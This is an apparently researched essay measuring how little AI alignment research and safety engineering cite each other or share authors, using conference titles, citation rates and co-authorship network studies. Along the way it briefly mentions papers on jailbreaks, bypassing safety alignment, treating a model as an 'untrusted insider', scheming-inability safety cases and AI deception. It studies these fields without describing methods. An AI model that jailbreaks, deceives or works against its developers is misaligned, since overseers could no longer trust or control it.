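The programmes of the engineering conferences can show whether safety engineers are also interested in alignment topics. Language models are the main subject of current alignment research, so papers about them at SafeComp are a reasonable but crude sign of shared topics. SafeComp accepted 15 full papers from 79 submissions in 2025, and researchr (2025), a bibliography website, lists all their titles. That year's workshops accepted 43 papers from 61 submissions, according to the workshop volume's description (SafeComp, 2025), and researchr lists 41 of those papers. The table also includes the 2026 conference, but not its workshops.

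| Programme | Titles | Titles that name language, generative or other general-purpose models | Of these, about the safety or reliability of the model or a system built on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeComp 2025, main papers | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| SafeComp 2025, workshop papers | 41 | 4 | 1 |
| SafeComp 2026, main papers | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| SafeComp 2026, position papers | 30 | 3 | 2 |

That makes 11 titles out of 109, and seven of them are mainly about using the model as a tool. Engineers used language models or other generative AI to write code for autonomous vehicles, extract requirements from safety standards, and help with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Askarpour and colleagues found that papers at safety venues also tended to treat older kinds of machine learning as tools. One of the seven is harder to classify because it weighs the risks and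 benefits of having language models help write assurance cases, so it is partly about whether engineers can trust the tool.

The other four are closer to alignment research. A 2025 workshop paper is about making language models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A 2026 main paper proposes five measures against hidden hazardous failures in systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. One position paper is about assuring a language model that extracts information from clinical reports, and the other is about estimating the uncertainty of general-purpose AI.

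None of the 109 titles refers to AI agents in the current sense of language models that carry out tasks on their own. The closest is a 2025 workshop paper on "multi-agent learning" for managing networks, where "agent" has its older meaning from reinforcement learning.

Safety engineers also publish on AI. About ten of the 23 main papers at SafeComp in 2026 mention AI or machine learning in the title, and most of these are about AI in physical or industrial systems, such as satellite navigation, medical devices and driving. This count is a minimum, since a paper can use a language model without naming it in the title. One of the three keynotes, given by the head of a robotics safety group at Amazon, was about the safety of "physical AI". Two of the 2026 workshops not in the table were new and specifically about AI, one on people relying too much on AI systems and the other on dependable AI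 in embedded devices.

DSN now also publishes on language models. Besides the 2026 paper on bypassing safety alignment, it accepted one that uses several agents to diagnose faults in services that run language models for customers, so "agents" appear in DSN's titles, though as a tool. DSN's *Conference Program* (2026) lists a workshop session on AI safety, security and risk that included a paper on using a language model's internal states to detect harm. That topic would fit under monitoring or interpretability in the LessWrong team's list.

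## How often the two literatures cite each other

The reference list of a SafeComp paper about language models may show whether its authors know any alignment research. With enough reference lists, an analyst can estimate how much each literature draws on the other.

### The cross-citation rate

For two literatures A and B, the cross-citation rate from A to B is a simple fraction:

rate from A to B = references from A to B ÷ all references from A

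A single figure for citations between the fields would hide how much the rate can differ by direction. Suppose that alignment papers contain 100,000 references, safety-engineering papers contain 2,000, and 100 references run each way (these numbers are invented). Then 0.1% of the references in alignment papers are to safety engineering, while 5% of the references in safety-engineering papers are to alignment research, a rate 50 times as high.

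A citation rate of 0.1% means little without knowing how much there was to cite. If safety engineering supplies one in every thousand papers that an alignment researcher could cite, random choice would also produce a rate of 0.1%. The observed rate is therefore usually compared with B's share of the citable papers, which are those in the database that already existed when the papers in A were being written. This comparison uses a simple null model, which calculates the rate expected if citations were random. The ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 1 if A cites B as often as chance would predict, and below 1 if A cites B less often.

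Researchers mostly cite their own field rather than choosing references at random, so the ratio between almost any two distinct fields is below 1. A ratio of 0.4 from alignment to safety engineering would look low if the ratio from alignment to computer security were 3, and high if the ratio to economics were 0.1. Papers also differ in how often anyone cites them. If few researchers in any field cite conference papers on railway signalling, that partly explains a low rate from alignment researchers. An analyst can allow for this by using B's share of all citations in the database, instead of its share of the papers, as the expected rate.

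### How missing records can reverse the result

Gaps in publication databases affect this measure more than most, because a reference counts only if the software can match it to a record. In an invented example, a set of alignment papers contains 40,000 references, of which the software can match 25,000. Safety engineering makes up 0.5% of the citable papers, so 125 of the matched references would be expected to go to it by chance. The actual number is 50, so the ratio of actual to expected references is 0.4, and the analyst reports that alignment researchers neglect safety engineering.

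Now suppose that the 15,000 unmatched references include another 200 to safety engineering.

| | Matched references only | All references |
|---|---|---|
| References in the alignment papers | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| References to safety engineering | 50 | 250 |
| Observed rate | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| References expected at 0.5% | 125 | 200 |
| Ratio of observed to expected | 0.4 | 1.25 |

With the full data, alignment researchers cite safety engineering more than chance would predict. Missing records alone make it look as if they cite it less than chance would predict.

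For this to happen, 1.3% of the unmatched references would have to go to safety engineering, compared with 0.2% of the matched ones. That large difference is possible because standards, workshop papers and practitioner conferences are typical of safety engineering and likely to have no record. The ratio would reach 1 if 150 of the unmatched references, or 1%, went to safety engineering. The example also keeps safety engineering's share of the citable papers at 0.5%. Adding the missing documents to the pool would raise that share, and at 0.63% the ratio would fall back to 1.

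An analyst can test for the problem by reading a random sample of the references the software failed to match. In a sample of 1,000, about 13 references would be to safety engineering work if the table's second column were right, and about two if the unmatched references resembled the matched ones.

Small reference counts are also hard to interpret. Fifty references could come from 50 papers, which would suggest that many teams read a little safety engineering, or from one long survey of safety cases, which would suggest only that a single team is well read. The number of citing papers is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of references.

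### Direct evidence

No published study appears to have measured how often either alignment research or safety engineering cites the other. Roytburg and Miller's network analysis of two neighbouring fields, AI safety and AI ethics, covered co-authorship rather than citations. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) nevertheless credits them with finding high "citation homophily", which would mean that each community mostly cites itself. Another co-authorship study, *What holds AI safety together?*, covers 200 AI safety papers, and a reader commented that an analysis of citation networks would complement it.

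The July 2016 version of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, has 170 references. None of them are to safety engineering under a strict rule that counts only papers from safety, reliability or dependability venues, safety standards, and textbooks on safety engineering.

A looser rule gives a higher rate. Three of the references are to papers on formally verifying aircraft or motorway traffic control, which means proving mathematically that the system has certain safety properties. The strict rule excludes them because they appeared at conferences on verification and on computer-controlled physical systems, but many safety engineers would consider the work part of their field. Counting these three gives a rate of 1.8%. Another three references are to papers on general methods for proving which states a physical system can reach, and counting them as well raises the rate to 3.5%.

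This is only an illustration, because one ten-year-old reference list is too short and too old to estimate the rate for alignment research. If safety engineering made up 0.5% of the citable papers, as in the invented example, an author choosing 170 references at random would pick none from safety engineering about 43% of the time. The chance of picking none would fall below 5% only at roughly 600 references. Even then, references from the same paper are not independent, because an author who knows one paper on safety cases probably knows several. A proper audit would need a random sample of papers from each field, a counting rule fixed in advance and at least two people applying it.

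Some recent papers cite both literatures, and many of them are about safety cases for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a SafeComp paper on generating parts of a safety case and an article in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* on autonomous trains. It also cites preprints on safety cases for the most advanced AI models and on manipulation by misaligned AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites a LessWrong post about AI takeover, an international aviation standard on safety management, and several works on Assurance 2.0, a method for assuring critical systems.

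Papers like these show that some cross-citation occurs, but they are a biased sample, because it would be hard to write about safety cases for AI without citing both fields. They also belong partly to both fields, as do papers on safe reinforcement learning, so the cross-citation rate depends on how the analyst classifies them.

### Clusters based on citations

CSET's Map of Science groups publications into research clusters by their citations to one another, without anyone deciding in advance where a field ends. If alignment researchers and safety engineers cited each other heavily, some of their papers should end up in the same clusters.

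Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used the map to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of having it specified directly. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword from their list and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 that seemed to focus on a safety topic. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped the clusters in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

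| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
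| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from human behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% |

The estimated shares are rough. Toner and Acharya give a margin of 10 percentage points, and the share for the cluster on inferring goals is 81% in their main text but 56% in their appendix.

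None of the eight clusters is mainly about hazard analysis, assurance or safety cases. The cluster closest to safety engineering covers testing and verifying machine-learning systems and contains about 5% of the papers.

This is little evidence that the fields don't cite each other, because the selection method would have produced much the same result even if they did. Toner and Acharya's keywords for robustness included "safety margin", "graceful degradation" and "fail-safe", all ordinary terms in safety engineering. A cluster about fail-safe railway signalling could therefore have passed the keyword test but been dropped because most of its papers were not about AI. Requiring half of a cluster's papers to be about AI made sense for a study of AI safety, but it removed most of the clusters where safety engineers' papers would be.

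The clusters are more informative about alignment research, which is spread across several of them. Work on reward learning is in clusters about robots, and Toner and Acharya suspect that much of it has little to do with alignment. For example, some of the researchers just want robots that respond better to individual users. General writing on the risks of advanced AI is in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers. Its most cited works include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and two popular books, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya left this cluster out of their eight because it was not mainly technical, and they judged only about 41% of it relevant to AI safety. If parts of alignment research are this far apart in their citations, they may also cite safety engineering at different rates, which an average could hide.

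These clusters predate a major update of the map in August 2021, so they also predate most research on aligning language models. Toner and Acharya list the closest match to each one in the updated map, so an analyst could use that map and start from safety engineering instead. The analyst would look up several years of SafeComp papers, note which clusters they fall in, and count the citations between those clusters and the ones that contain alignment research. This method would not exclude safety engineering from the start, because it doesn't require a cluster to be mostly about AI.

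### A comparison with AI safety and AI ethics

The closest large measurement covers AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that often disagree in public about which AI risks matter most. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers collected up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers come from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, and go back to 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from the collection in their 2025 survey, which they extended with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

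They gave each paper's title, abstract and full text to a language model, GPT-6 Luna, and had it judge whether the paper referred to the other field at all. It found no reference to ethics in 60% of the safety papers and no reference to safety in 75% of the ethics papers. (Nineteen papers with no full text online are excluded.)

Most of the references were superficial. The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A paper that scored below 3 on both counted as "disengaged", even if it cited the other field in passing. About 40% of safety papers referred to ethics, and 34% of all safety papers referred to ethics but were disengaged. For ethics papers, the corresponding figures were 25% and 21%. Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged.

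Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on the 172 papers it had first placed outside the disengaged group and on a random 100 from inside it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later values are not an independent test because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores.

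This check also doesn't cover the judgement behind the 60% and 75%. Giving a paper the lowest engagement score, which means it never addresses the other field, is nearly the same judgement, but the reported agreement covers all four scores together. The error rate of the two percentages is therefore unknown. The model would have overstated the gap if it missed brief citations, and understated it if it counted any use of the word "fairness" as a reference to ethics.

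The percentages are also shares of papers, not of references, so they can't be compared directly with a cross-citation rate. If every safety paper had 50 references and 40% of the papers had exactly one reference to ethics, the cross-citation rate would be only 0.8%. The share of papers shows how common any contact is, and the rate shows how much of a field's references come from outside it.

The figures for alignment and safety engineering could well be lower than those for safety and ethics. Safety and ethics researchers study many of the same AI systems and can find each other's work at the same large conferences, yet most of their papers don't mention the other field. Safety engineers mostly publish at venues that few machine-learning researchers attend. But alignment researchers can cite safety engineers without entering a political argument, which may make them more willing to do so.

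The same method could settle the question with fairly little work if people first checked a random sample of the model's yes-or-no answers. They would also have to redraw the boundary between the two literatures, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety half includes at least one paper on safety cases.

### Different sizes and different problems

If a full study did find that the two literatures rarely cite each other, the low rate could have several causes other than the fields ignoring each other, and each would produce different patterns in the data.

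Safety engineering is a small field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 20,160 papers accepted in 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. SafeComp accepted 58 that year, including workshop papers, or about one for every 350. AI safety papers made up 6.4% of Silva's total, as judged by a language model. Even if alignment researchers read only those, they would have about 22 to read for each SafeComp paper.

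Comparing the rate with safety engineering's share of the citable papers corrects for size. If size alone explained the rate, the ratio of observed to expected references would be close to 1 in both directions, and the uncorrected rate from safety engineering to alignment would be much higher than the reverse, because engineers would have much more alignment research to cite. Low ratios in both directions would need another explanation.

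The citation rate also depends on which papers count as AI safety. Silva's categories reserve the label for work on highly capable systems and put work on robustness and uncertainty in narrow or deployed models in a separate class. Papers in that class are probably more likely to cite safety engineers, because using a model in a car or a hospital involves familiar engineering problems. Leaving them out would therefore probably lower the rate.

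Another possible reason is that the fields work on different problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes this division explicit. It sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its actions will cause harm. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

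Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on people's. They consider severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the paper's scope. For misalignment, they draw on computer security instead, and propose treating a model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be stealing secrets, in case it is working against its developers. If other alignment researchers think the same way, they have good reason to cite security research more often than safety engineering.

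SafeComp and DSN also cover security, so the division is less clean than it looks. Shah and colleagues use several ideas that safety engineers would recognise, including safety cases, staged deployment and layers of protection that back each other up. A philosophical paper, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), accepts that many technical areas of AI safety can be seen as examples of safety engineering, but argues that defining the whole field as a branch of engineering would exclude some projects that aim to prevent harm from AI.

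Some people on the engineering side argue that their methods apply to more than simple mistakes. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of AI risks. It contrasts the technical view of safety in the AI debate with the work of Nancy Leveson, a leading system safety researcher whose approach covers organisations as well as machines. It welcomes the report's mention of system safety but argues that the discipline has many more lessons, concepts and methods to offer. On this view, alignment researchers who cite little safety engineering are missing work relevant to their own problems.

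An analyst could test whether a difference in problems explains the low citation rate by comparing alignment papers on different subjects. Both fields, for example, are concerned with monitoring a system while it runs. If alignment papers on monitoring cited safety engineering much more often than those on reward learning did, researchers would seem to be citing it where it was relevant. If both groups hardly cited it, a difference in problems would not be enough to explain the low rate.

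### Influence without citation

Ideas can also spread between fields without being cited. Once a concept is familiar, authors stop citing its source, just as few biologists cite Darwin when they mention natural selection. They may also cite a more recent paper from their own field, where they found the idea, instead of the original source.

Shah and colleagues' discussion of safety cases seems to be an example of the second. They define a safety case in nearly the same terms as a safety engineer would, but for the two kinds they think are currently most practical, they cite a 2024 paper on AI by Clymer and colleagues. One kind argues that a model is incapable of causing the harm, and the other that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. If Clymer and colleagues drew on safety engineers, then safety engineering has influenced DeepMind's plan through their paper,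 and a count of direct references would miss that influence. Counting the works cited by a paper's references would pick up some of it, but also many irrelevant links, since almost any two papers in computing are connected within a few steps.

Any uncited influence from safety engineering should also be visible in how alignment researchers work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that checked ten alignment papers against norms drawn partly from safety engineering. None of the ten met the norm of independent verification, which requires someone other than the original team to check the result.

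Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share could still be as high as 27.8%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In the pilot, evaluation of worst cases was also concentrated in a few parts of alignment research and absent from the sampled papers on two major topics, learning from human feedback and the inner workings of models. These results count against the idea that alignment research has quietly adopted safety engineering's standards of evidence. They are weaker evidence about whether it has borrowed concepts, which are easier to adopt than a demanding practice like independent checking.

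### Rediscovery

A low rate could also mean that alignment researchers are unknowingly repeating older work. Of the possible explanations, this one would mean the most wasted time, since researchers could have improved a method instead of reinventing it. It is also hard to prove, because an analyst would need to find the same idea in both fields and show that the later authors did not know about the earlier work and would have benefited from it.

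The forum post *Alignment Gaps* makes this accusation about alignment research and other parts of academic AI. Its author, who worked at the telecoms company Ericsson, compared four alignment topics with older research that seemed closely related. The author calls the results an "informed guess" and admits a bias towards formal methods, especially the study of argumentation.

The best-supported case is debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue about a question and a person judges which has given the more useful information. According to the post, the preprint that introduced the idea did not mention roughly two decades of research on formal argument games, in which fixed rules determine what each side may say, when it may say it and what counts as winning. Other researchers later used this older work to formalise AI debate in at least two ways. This is good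 evidence that the work was relevant, but not that it would have improved the original proposal.

The post makes similar claims about two other topics. It connects research on aligning AI with human values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It also connects interpretability research to formal verification. The fourth topic, cooperation between AI systems, is a partial exception because the author thinks its main agenda-setting preprint covered earlier research well.

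The older fields in the post do not include safety engineering, so the post provides no direct evidence about how alignment research relates to it. Formal verification is the closest of those fields, because engineers use it on safety-critical systems such as aircraft controllers.

One reader objected that the post was sometimes like asking why a paper on human psychology did not cite one on mouse psychology. Psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists, but they don't need to discuss it every time. Similarly, the reader thought a paper on interpreting large neural networks could ignore decision trees, a much simpler kind of model. The reader thought the case was less clear for research on preferences, because much of it is more like engineering than science, and people who propose a solution should compare it with earlier attempts.

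The author replied that researchers don't have to cite everything loosely related to their work, but should do a quick search for similar research and either mention what they find, explain why it doesn't apply, or use it and show where it falls short. Another reader suspected that much of the AI safety field either isolates itself from academia on purpose or doesn't want to engage with academic research, and that the distrust might be mutual. Neither the post nor the replies measure how common any of this is.

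*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* praised the verification of aircraft collision avoidance as impressive and successful, but noted that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification was often not feasible. A count of references would record this as three links to neighbouring work, without showing that the researchers knew about the approach and had a reason for not relying on it.

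Researchers disagree about whether that reason still holds. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proving an AI system will never do a certain thing, whatever its input, was feasible only for small neural networks. *Alignment Gaps* claims that modern tools need only seconds to verify properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it cites only personal communication. The two claims may be about different properties, since it is much easier to prove that a slightly altered image will keep its label than to prove that a model will never deceive its users. It is reasonable for alignment researchers to leave verification out if it can handle only the first kind of property, but if it can be extended to the second, they are overlooking a tool that engineers already use.

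## Researchers who publish in both

A reference shows at most that an author has read something from another field. Publishing in that field, or writing a paper with someone who works in it, takes closer contact. No published study appears to have counted the researchers who have published in both alignment research and safety engineering, or those who have written papers with someone from the other field. The available evidence comes from co-authorship networks of other groups and from the publication records of a few individuals.

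### Measuring the overlap

Suppose that 20,000 people have written alignment papers, 2,000 have written safety-engineering papers, and 200 of them have written both (all the numbers are invented). Counting each person once gives 21,800 people. An analyst can divide the shared authors by everyone or by the smaller group:

shared authors ÷ all authors = 200 ÷ 21,800 = 0.9%

shared authors ÷ authors in the smaller group = 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10%

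Statisticians call the 0.9% the Jaccard index and the 10% the overlap coefficient. The Jaccard index is easy to misread when one group is much larger than the other. Even if all 2,000 safety engineers also published on alignment, the index would be only 10%. The overlap coefficient would be 100%, although nine in ten alignment authors would never have published safety engineering. Reporting the share of each group that publishes in both fields is clearer. In the example, that is 10% of the safety engineers and 1% of the alignment authors.

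Whether 200 shared authors is a lot depends on how many would be expected by chance. If the two groups, of 20,000 and 2,000 people, were random draws from 500,000 computing researchers, about 80 people would be in both (20,000 × 2,000 ÷ 500,000), and 200 would be 2.5 times the expected number. If the pool were 100,000 researchers, the expected number would be 400, and 200 would be half of it. The analyst therefore has to say who could plausibly have joined either field.

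Authors with only one paper also distort the result, because they can't have published in both fields unless that paper counts for both. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 safety engineers have a single paper in the corpus. Excluding them raises the share who publish in both fields from 10% (200 of 2,000) to 25% (200 of 800). Both figures are worth reporting, since the 25% describes people who publish more than once and the 10% describes everyone, including practitioners who may publish once in a career.

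The count also depends on name matching. Francis Rhys Ward, for example, has published on assurance and on deception by AI systems under three versions of his name. He is "Francis Rhys Ward" on a 2020 paper at a SafeComp workshop, "Francis Ward" on a 2023 NeurIPS paper, and "Rhys Ward" on *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the University of York. The dblp page for *Francis Rhys Ward* lists both papers, but another author database splits them between two people. Its page for *Francis Ward* has the NeurIPS paper and one on medical imaging, while its page for *Francis Rhys Ward* has the SafeComp workshop paper. An analyst who used that database to find people who had published at both NeurIPS and SafeComp would miss him.

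A search by venue could miss him too, because the university repository's record for the workshop paper, Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2020), includes the workshop's name but not SafeComp's.

### A worked example from AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study of AI safety and AI ethics is the closest model for a similar study of alignment and safety engineering. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT and AIES, which cover ethics, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

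Roytburg and Miller then wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept the papers that matched at least one, just under 12,000 in all. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each title and abstract whether the main topic was really safety or ethics. Two people who reviewed 120 of these classifications agreed with 91% and 94% of them. The final set has 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

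Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper that scores 1 is labeled "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. The set contains 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author's score is calculated the same way, across all of their papers.

Finally, they built a graph in which each point is an author and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author but have never written together are two steps apart. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, partly because the result would otherwise depend on how many one-paper authors each field had.

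Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join authors in the same group. They also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and at how many of those chains run through the best-connected people. To see what chance would produce, they used one null model that keeps all the links but shuffles the authors' labels, and another that keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they link to.

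| Measure | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between authors of the same group | 83.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not given |

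Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two communities are "deeply insular" and that a few people hold them together.

### How well the results hold up

The published author labels are a weak point because they depend on keyword counts, which were less accurate than the language model at assigning papers to safety or ethics. One ethics keyword in a whole career is enough to change an author's label from safety to mixed.

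The keyword error rates are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The unrelated papers in the test came from NeurIPS, but only 13% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword, and only 9.5% of the final papers matched keywords from both lists. With false-positive rates of 41% and 56%, at least one of those two shares should be much higher. The language model's filter was also uneven, keeping 98% of matching ICLR papers and 53% of matching NeurIPS papers, although the two conferences publish similar work.

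A larger problem is that 51.0% of the authors with two or more papers are mixed. If the homophily calculation treated mixed authors as a third group, many links within that group would count as insular, even though their work covers both fields. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated mixed authors, but their percentages allow a check. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are to other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are to other ethics authors. That means 2.77 safety–safety links and 2.14 ethics–ethics links for every link between the fields. With only these two groups, links within a field make up 4.92 of every 5.92 links, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

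The calculation doesn't allow for links to a third group, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out every link involving a mixed author or assigned each mixed author to one side. If they left those links out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors and excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

The mixed label applies to about 9% of authors with one paper and 51.0% of those with at least two. Some of this difference is automatic, since each extra paper is another chance to match a keyword from the other list. But it also suggests that many regular authors have at least touched on both subjects.

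The 83.1% is still well above chance. Roytburg and Miller report that it is statistically significant but don't give the value expected by chance. In the same link counts, safety authors account for about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors for 45%. If links formed at random in those proportions, about 51% would join authors of the same group (0.55² + 0.45²).

This expected value depends heavily on group sizes, so the 83.1% can't serve as a benchmark for other fields. With 20,000 alignment authors and 2,000 safety engineers, ignoring the 200 who are both, random links would give a homophily of 83% if everyone had the same number of co-authors. A homophily of about 83% would therefore indicate no separation between alignment and safety engineering, although it indicates strong separation between safety and ethics.

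The evidence that a few people hold the network together is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics, but they are still on 52.9% when the field labels are assigned at random. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with the two fields. Co-authorship networks generally have a few very prolific people, and many chains pass through them whichever groups an analyst compares.

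Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile because the share of chains that run through the top 1% falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But 1% of 4,564 is about 46 people, so that removal would remove all of them. The share is also zero in both null models.

The results on distance are mixed. Within five steps, a researcher can reach 16.9% of the people in the other field, compared with 21.5% when labels are random. But an appendix to the longer version by Roytburg and Miller also gives the figures within each field:

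| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. At seven steps, pairs in different fields no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for pairs in the same field. Ethics researchers have few connections overall, which explains part of the distance between the fields.

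The expected value of 21.5% may also be too high. If the labels were shuffled only among authors with a pure label, the expected share would be the average over all pairs of such authors, which is about 18.6%. The 21.5% figure could mean that the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who probably have more links because they have more papers. With an expected share of 18.6%, the shortfall would be 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6.

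### What a repeat with safety engineering would need

None of the study's 12 conferences is a safety-engineering venue, so changing the labels would not extend the study to safety engineering. A regular SafeComp author appears in the data only if they have also published at one of the AI conferences. The language model was also instructed to reject papers on "traditional software engineering topics not specific to AI" and papers that merely apply AI in another domain, which would exclude much of what SafeComp publishes. The printed list of safety keywords includes "fail-safe" and "formal verification" but not "hazard", "assurance" or "safety case".

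Anyone repeating this would need complete author lists from SafeComp, DSN and ISSC. SafeComp is probably the easiest of the three. Ward's dblp page includes a paper from SafeComp's 2020 workshops, and Askarpour and colleagues used dblp and journal websites to search the venues in their survey, including SafeComp. It is unconfirmed whether dblp covers all of DSN and ISSC. If ISSC is missing, someone would have to copy names from its programmes.

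Each paper would need separate labels for venue and topic, so that an analyst could distinguish people who publish at the other field's venues from people who only take up its subjects. For example, *Dr Radouane Bouchekir*, a page from the German software research institute fortiss, lists a paper at DSN's 2025 workshops on detecting hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), along with several papers on building assurance cases. If papers were labelled only by venue, the hallucination paper would count as safety engineering, and Bouchekir would appear to have no connection to research on language models. If they were labelled only by topic, it would probably count as machine learning, and he would be classed as working in both fields without having published outside engineering venues.

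The study would have to cover a long period because SafeComp has few authors. If each of the 58 papers at SafeComp and its workshops in 2025 had four authors and nobody appeared twice, there would be 232 people, and a rule requiring two papers would exclude many of them. Ten years of SafeComp might still produce fewer regular authors than one recent NeurIPS. A long period would also include people who change fields, whom a study of the past two or three years would miss.

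With groups this unequal, the analyst should compare homophily with its expected value and also report the number of shared authors and their share of each field. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so the analyst could build on them for much of the network analysis. But leaving out preprints, as Roytburg and Miller did, would miss any collaboration between an alignment researcher and a safety engineer that appeared only as a preprint.

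### The network inside AI safety

Another network, from 2026, covers only AI safety. A team of social science PhD students chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that they believed practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers and followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as well as Google Scholar results for prominent researchers. They compared their selection with four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

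Every pair of authors on a paper gets a link with a weight of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors. The weight is 1 for a paper with two authors and a third for a paper with ten. This keeps papers with very long author lists from dominating the network.

More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% have different affiliations on different papers, but these people make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two others. Most of them moved between universities, companies and non-profits in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities are more central. The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where different kinds of institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

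Readers objected mainly to the selection. One pointed out that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding similar programmes' published lists would bring the total to 400 or 500. The same reader thought universities might look central only because these programmes borrow mentors from them. Another asked the students to state their selection rule openly, because it amounted to what certain people treat as canon. The students replied that they planned to test a larger set, and that they had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the picture of a field with so many kinds of participants.

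These objections affect the main finding, because a network of 200 landmark papers will probably look well connected. Famous papers are likely to share famous authors, and a paper with 50 authors connects all 50 at once. In Roytburg and Miller's wider selection, by contrast, only 40% of safety pairs are within seven steps of each other. The importance of people with several affiliations may also partly reflect how many papers they have written, since someone with more papers has more chances both to change employer and to connect other authors.

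The students sorted authors by type of institution, not by discipline, so the network can't show how many are safety engineers. But their list of papers is public, and checking in dblp which of the 1,815 authors have published at SafeComp would give a first direct estimate of the overlap, at least for the best-known part of AI safety.

### Individual researchers

Francis Rhys Ward has the clearest record in both fields. According to his MATS biography, he began working on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2019. He has worked at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and at several AI safety organisations, and he wrote his doctorate on AI deception.

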